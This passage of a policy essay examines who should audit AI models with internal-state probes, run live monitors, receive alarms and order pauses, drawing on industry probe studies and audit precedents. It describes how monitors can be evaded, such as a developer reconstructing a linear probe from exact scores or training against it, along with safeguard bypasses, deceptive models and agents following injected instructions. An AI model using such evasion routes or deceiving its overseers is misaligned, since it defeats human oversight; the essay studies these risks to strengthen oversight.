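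The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels for audits, which show how much confidence readers can place in the findings. Auditors should get deeper access at higher levels, which may include access to model internals. The third column below applies the levels to a deception probe and is an illustration, not part of the proposal.

| Level | What Brundage and colleagues intend | What it could mean for a probe |
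|---|---|---|
| 1 | A baseline for all frontier AI, equal to the best practice of early 2026. The auditor relies heavily on the company's information. | The auditor reads scores from the developer's probe and tests the model with prompts. |
| 2 | A near-term goal for the leading companies, with more non-public information and a view of the whole company. | The auditor fits and runs its own probe on the developer's machines. |
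| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust. Not yet feasible. | The auditor also gets independent evidence of which model ran, such as a hardware attestation. |
| 4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. Not yet feasible. | The auditor can show that the developer has hidden no other model or records. |

The grades would stop a company from presenting a brief test with prompts as a full audit, and would make agreements easier to compare. For example, METR's autumn work at Anthropic resembles level 2 in its use of private documents and interviews, but there is no public evidence that it included a probe.

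Private auditors could grow faster and pay better than a public agency. A company that had to satisfy several governments could show them all the same audit, and no single government could silence every auditor. But a government that wanted lenient AI audits could still put pressure on the body that oversees the auditors. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, is exposed to this kind of pressure. In 2010 the US Supreme Court ruled that the SEC must be able to dismiss the board's members at will, and in 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC.

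The PCAOB's record also shows that licensed auditors often do poor work. Its inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, though the share among all audits is probably lower because inspectors select riskier audits. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, agreed to pay $50 million after its staff obtained secret lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and reworked some of the files. A developer that learned in advance which probe an auditor would use could similarly prepare its model.

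### Who should pay the auditors?

If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. One option is pooled funding, in which all developers pay into a common fund and an independent body assigns the auditors and pays them from it.

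*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

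The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the pooled funding contributed. Repeat measurements may have mattered as much, and they are harder to arrange for AI because there is often no clear outcome to check a probe against. An overseer could still check whether the auditor ran the probe properly, left out alarms, or chose a threshold that made the results look better.

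Pooled funding would also prevent developers from rewarding lenient reports with large contracts, but they could no longer choose the evaluators that know their systems best. The body that assigns auditors could limit this loss by keeping each auditor at one developer for a few years before rotation. A compulsory levy would work better than voluntary contributions, which a company could stop paying if it disliked the auditors' findings.

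### What other industries chose

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine other settings and recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical audits of AI models, especially those with grey-box or white-box access. Private auditors under public oversight could handle black-box tests and reviews of a company's security and management. The paper's reasons are the scale of the risks, the sensitivity of the information, and the high cost of checking a developer's claims.

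By this reasoning, a public body should take part in running internal-state monitors even if private firms do most other audits. Stein and colleagues also conclude that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US might need hundreds of staff for the work, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. Neither the AI Office's evaluation unit nor CAISI is close to that size. If either had sole responsibility for white-box audits now, it would probably complete very few.

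Private certification can fail when the auditor sees too little, as it did with breast implants in Europe. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled its implants with cheap industrial silicone. A German firm, TÜV Rheinland, had certified PIP's quality system after announced visits, but the rules did not require it to test the implants. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The EU later required certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. An AI auditor who reads only a developer's summary of its probe results is in a similar position to TÜV Rheinland, even with a licence.

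Public and private bodies can also work together on an evaluation. The European Commission can order a developer to open its model and can appoint private experts to run the evaluation, much as British financial regulators order reports from skilled persons. The experts would have the legal backing that METR and Transluce lack, and the Commission would not need to employ every specialist. To avoid conflicts of interest, it could keep a standing list of experts who accept no work from developers, but it would have to pay them enough to make up for the lost contracts.

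## Who should run monitors on models in use, and who should receive the alarms?

The developer has to run the monitors on a model in use, because the monitors work inside the system that answers customers. But other parties can test them, supply some of them, or receive their alarms.

An audit checks a model for a limited time, mostly on texts the auditor chose. If the auditor's probe raises a false alarm, someone spends an hour investigating it. A live monitor scores every interaction, often while a customer waits for the answer, and nobody knows in advance which interactions are harmful. A monitor can also run throughout training, while the weights it depends on keep changing.

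The probes that Google and Anthropic have described for live use are meant to detect users who want help with cyberattacks or weapons, whereas many audit probes are meant to detect deception by the model. This difference affects who should receive the alarms, because a developer can judge a suspicious customer fairly well, but an alarm about deception is evidence against its own product.

### How developers use probes on live traffic

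*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes score the user's prompt, not the model's answer, using activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to have a language model read the prompt.

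The system has two thresholds. It allows prompts that score below the lower one, treats those above the upper one as attacks, and sends the rest to a language model to classify. A version that sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since put probes into its public Gemini service.

Anthropic's system scores the whole exchange while the model writes its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that the probe reads every layer and keeps a running average of its scores, so a single odd word is unlikely to set it off. If the score is high, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. If the combined score is still too high, the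 system blocks the answer.

In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the company's first system, which had no probe. People paid to break the new system found one serious weakness in about 1,700 hours of work.

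### Long and unfamiliar inputs

Google's researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on attacks hidden in prompts of about 900,000 tokens, mostly ordinary code. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all the tokens missed 99% of these attacks, because the harmless tokens far outnumbered the harmful ones. In a made-up example, if 1,000 harmful tokens score 5 each and 899,000 harmless ones score −1, the average is −0.99, almost the same as the −1 for an entirely harmless prompt.

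Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution, but a long prompt has more tokens that might score high by accident. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but raised false alarms on 82% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose a design that takes the highest average score over any ten consecutive tokens. It missed 3% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

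The selected probe did much worse on disguised attacks. It missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the same prompts, missed 21%. The probe also missed 26% of attacks that built up gradually over a conversation, even though its training data included such conversations.

Setting the threshold is partly a judgement about how to weigh inconvenience to ordinary users against missed attacks. Google's formula gives false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks, so Google would accept an extra 0.1 percentage points of false alarms only if misses fell by more than one percentage point. That may be sensible for a service with very few attackers, but a public authority might choose a different weight, especially for attacks that could kill people.

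### Nine real alarms among ten thousand

Suppose a service handles 10 million interactions a day and one in a million is harmful. Its monitor detects 90% of the harmful interactions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day the monitor will catch 9 of the 10 harmful interactions and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. At ten minutes each, reviewing every alarm would take about 1,670 hours a day, which is the work of about 209 full-time reviewers.

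A second check can make this manageable. Suppose another AI model reads every flagged interaction and passes on 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones. The reviewers would then receive about 8 real alarms and 100 false ones, which is 18 hours of work for just over two people. But the system would then miss about two of the ten harmful interactions instead of one.

These figures assume that the second model rarely makes the same mistakes as the probe. If the same harmless texts confused both, and the second model passed on 10% of the probe's false alarms, the review would take 21 people. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less closely related than those of two separate classifiers, which is a good reason to combine different kinds of monitor.

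*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) shows that a second check can also discard correct alarms. It tested a probe meant to detect when AI agents give in to pressure to leak information. Only 24% of the calls the probe flagged were real leaks. But at strict thresholds, a text-based monitor missed most leaks, so acting only when both agreed meant missing leaks that the probe had caught.

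Few outside bodies could handle the raw alarms. Neither the European Commission's evaluation unit nor METR's team inside Anthropic is nearly large enough to review the raw alarms from even one service of this size. Either could perhaps handle 108 filtered alarms a day. But whoever designs the filter would decide which alarms the outside reviewers see, so those reviewers would need to test the filter as well as the probe.

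The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on what an alarm leads to. At Anthropic's rate of 0.05%, a service with 10 million exchanges a day would refuse 5,000 of them. Most of those customers would be annoyed, but nobody would have to read their conversations. If the service reported the same alarms to the police, thousands of innocent people a day could come under suspicion.

### When does a score justify an alarm?

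Gao (2026) argued in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a good AUROC is not enough to justify acting on a probe's alarms. Before relying on an alarm, an operator should know exactly what it predicts, how often it will be wrong per task, and whether the threshold will work on new cases.

In one of Gao's tests, the probe had to predict whether an AI agent would carry out a malicious instruction it had read, hidden in a tool's output. One version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. Two other monitors had thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate, but their actual rates were 19% and 20%.

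False alarms also add up over a long task. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless task has a 40% chance of at least one over 10 steps and a 64% chance over 20. A developer that reports a false alarm rate per step could therefore make a monitor seem much more usable than it is.

Setting a strict threshold takes many harmless examples. The simplest method sets it at the highest score among n harmless cases. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most α, the operator needs (1 − α)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05. That requires 59 independent cases for a 5% rate and about 3,000 for the 0.1% rate in the example above. The cases also have to resemble those the monitor will meet in use, which is harder to ensure.

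The test with hidden instructions used only one small model and slightly fewer harmful cases than planned. It also counted ten attempts at the same task as one case, which makes false alarms more likely. In two other tests, adding activations to a text monitor clearly improved detection at the strict threshold. The results are a reason to ask developers for error rates at the threshold they use, but they don't justify giving up on probes.

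### Probes that go stale

A well-tested probe can work less well after the developer updates the model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes to two small open models, changed the models in 12 ways and retested the same probes. Compressing the weights to save memory lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%.

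Across all the updates, large drops occurred in 57% of tests of probes for personal information, but in only 8% of tests of probes that tell unsafe requests from similar safe ones. The losses were also more serious at strict thresholds than AUROC suggests. For probes that detect harmful requests, the median loss of AUROC was only 0.024, but the median detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by ten percentage points.

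Duan made the repair by adjusting the updated model's activations to line up with the old ones, without any new labelled examples. In a further test, this fixed all 111 cases that needed repair. The models were small, so the repair may be harder after a major update to a frontier model. An outsider could make the repair only with access to the new activations. During training, the checks and repairs would have to continue for as long as the weights keep changing.

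### Privacy when the evidence is spread out

A monitor that scores one interaction at a time will miss an attack that the user splits into harmless-looking pieces. OpenAI's Aleah Houze gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. A monitor needs a record of past interactions to detect such patterns.

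Anthropic therefore keeps business customers' prompts and answers for 30 days when they use its most capable models. By default no employee can read them, but an automatic flag can open a conversation to what Anthropic describes as a small set of approved reviewers. The company expected the policy to be unpopular, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

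OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a different approach, called Private Safety Processing. The system looks for patterns across interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the text of those interactions. The data stays on the customer's systems, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys that the customer holds. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the system does not cover consumer versions of ChatGPT and that OpenAI gave no technical details at the time.

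Anthropic has since announced a similar option for businesses, which it plans to introduce in stages from autumn 2026. It worked on the design with security chiefs from large banks. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, they wanted to settle who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can access, and when a person may look at the data.

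The last of these questions is why a monitor's accuracy affects privacy. In the example above, if every alarm were reviewed, strangers would read 10,000 harmless conversations a day, or 100 with the second check. Keeping the data on the customer's own systems reduces the risk of theft, but it protects privacy much less if reviewers keep reading the data because of false alarms.

### Four ways to divide the work

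| Arrangement | User privacy | Speed | Secrecy of the monitor | Developer's temptation to weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer runs it and reports totals | No new readers | Can stop an answer midway | Only the developer knows it | Strong |
| An outsider tests it with planted cases | The tests need no customer data | Reveals faults only when a test takes place | Testers learn what gets through | Weaker, if the developer cannot recognise the tests |
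| An outsider supplies a monitor that the developer runs unseen | Good if only scores leave the machine | Can be immediate for a simple probe | Hidden from the developer | Hard to act on directly |
| An authority receives serious alarms | Officials see private conversations | Too slow to stop one answer, but fast enough to stop a campaign | More people know what sets it off | Can avoid raising alarms, but not bury those already sent |

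Alarm totals are easy to publish, but they are useful only alongside the monitor's error rates and a list of every change to it. Suppose the developer in the example raised its threshold so that false alarms fell from 0.1% to 0.05% and detection from 90% to 70%. Alarms would fall by half, to about 5,000 a day, and the public might think that misuse had fallen, even though the monitor would be missing three harmful interactions a day instead of one.

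Developers sometimes choose to accept more alarms. Anthropic set the classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5 to block more harmless requests than before, to be surer of catching dangerous ones. It also publishes accounts of cyberattacks it has detected and stopped, most recently in a September 2026 threat report. These accounts help other defenders, but they can cover only the attacks the company noticed.

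Planted cases can measure how much the monitor misses. An outsider opens ordinary accounts, sends requests that the monitor should catch, and counts how many it catches. If it catches 90 out of 100, the true detection rate for requests of that kind is probably between 82% and 95%. A fall to 70 at the next test would be far too large to be chance, and could come from a higher threshold or an outdated probe. The test set should include very long prompts, disguised requests and conversations that develop slowly, because Google's probes did worst on these.

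The developer must not be able to recognise the test accounts, though a few of its staff may need to know about them so that nobody reports the testers to the police. Testers should keep their successful attacks secret until the developer has fixed the fault. Outside testing of this kind is already fairly common, though usually with the developer's knowledge, as when the UK and US government institutes tested Anthropic's classifiers. On a version without a probe, experts outside Anthropic's bounty programme found attacks that worked on every kind of question tested, although the programme's participants had found no such attacks.

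Testers can plant misuse by a user much more easily than deception by a model. They can ask for help with a cyberattack, but they cannot make a normal model deceive someone of its own accord. They could insert a recorded lie into a conversation or train a copy of the model to deceive, but these may not resemble deception that a model developed by itself. A good result on planted misuse is therefore little evidence that a deception probe works.

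Hiding the monitor would do the most to prevent the developer from training against its signal. The outsider's probe could run in a secure enclave and report only to the outsider, much as a drug trial's monitoring committee sees results that the sponsor does not. Even if the code is hidden, a developer that receives exact scores from a linear probe and knows which layer it reads gets one equation for the unknown numbers w and b from each score. For a model with 4,096 activations per token, 4,097 suitable texts would generally be enough to work out the whole probe. The developer should therefore get alarms without scores, and perhaps only after a delay.

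That delay conflicts with stopping harmful answers quickly. One solution is for the developer to block answers with its own probe while the outsider's hidden probe looks for what the first one missed. The developer could still train its model against a similar probe, so the outsider should train the hidden probe on different examples. An independent body would also have to inspect the hidden probe before use and after each change, since the developer could not check that it was safe for users.

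US law already sets a precedent for sending alarms to an authority by requiring AI companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review and reporting, even for customers whose data it otherwise does not retain. A reviewer can usually judge such an image by looking at it. Signs of a planned cyberattack or a deceptive model are much more ambiguous, so a duty to report them should apply only after someone has confirmed the alarm.

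In the example, about eight real alarms a day would reach the authority after review. The developer's reviewers could hide a serious case by dismissing it, so the authority should also check a random sample of dismissed alarms. If it checked 10% of them, and the developer wrongly dismissed one real alarm a day for 30 days, the authority would have about a 4% chance of missing all 30.

Direct reporting is easiest to justify for alarms about the model itself, especially while the developer is training it or using it internally. These alarms usually don't involve members of the public, and the developer has the strongest reason to conceal them. Reporting alarms about customer misuse reduces privacy more, and the developer has less reason to conceal them.

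### Who may order a pause?

The developer can routinely stop one answer or suspend one account automatically. Withdrawing a model affects everyone who uses it, and a recent example shows how badly prepared companies and governments are for that decision.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on both models. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

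Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small because several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this account, but if it is right, a quick comparison with other models could have avoided most of the disruption. Before redeploying the models, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests.

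Anthropic and several other companies have since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for such discoveries. The scale rates each one by how much the method adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. A shared scale would help, although regulated companies should not have the final say on it. The draft covers only cyberattacks, so it would not provide guidance on responding to signs that a model was deceiving its developer.

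Developers sometimes pause voluntarily. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training work because of safety concerns, while Anthropic said it saw no need to do the same, Axios reported. At least one person at each developer should be able to order a pause immediately without asking the product's managers. An outside evaluator should be able to demand an urgent decision from the board and alert the authority, but probably should not be able to withdraw a model on its own, because one false alarm could disrupt millions of users.

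A public authority should have the power to order a model paused or withdrawn, as the European Commission already does in urgent cases. A probe score alone should not be enough to justify an order. Someone should first read the transcript, repeat the test, and check that the probe still works on the current version of the model. The order should expire after a few days unless the authority renews it and gives reasons. Pausing a training run or a company's internal use of a model disrupts far fewer people than withdrawing a public service, so it should require less evidence.
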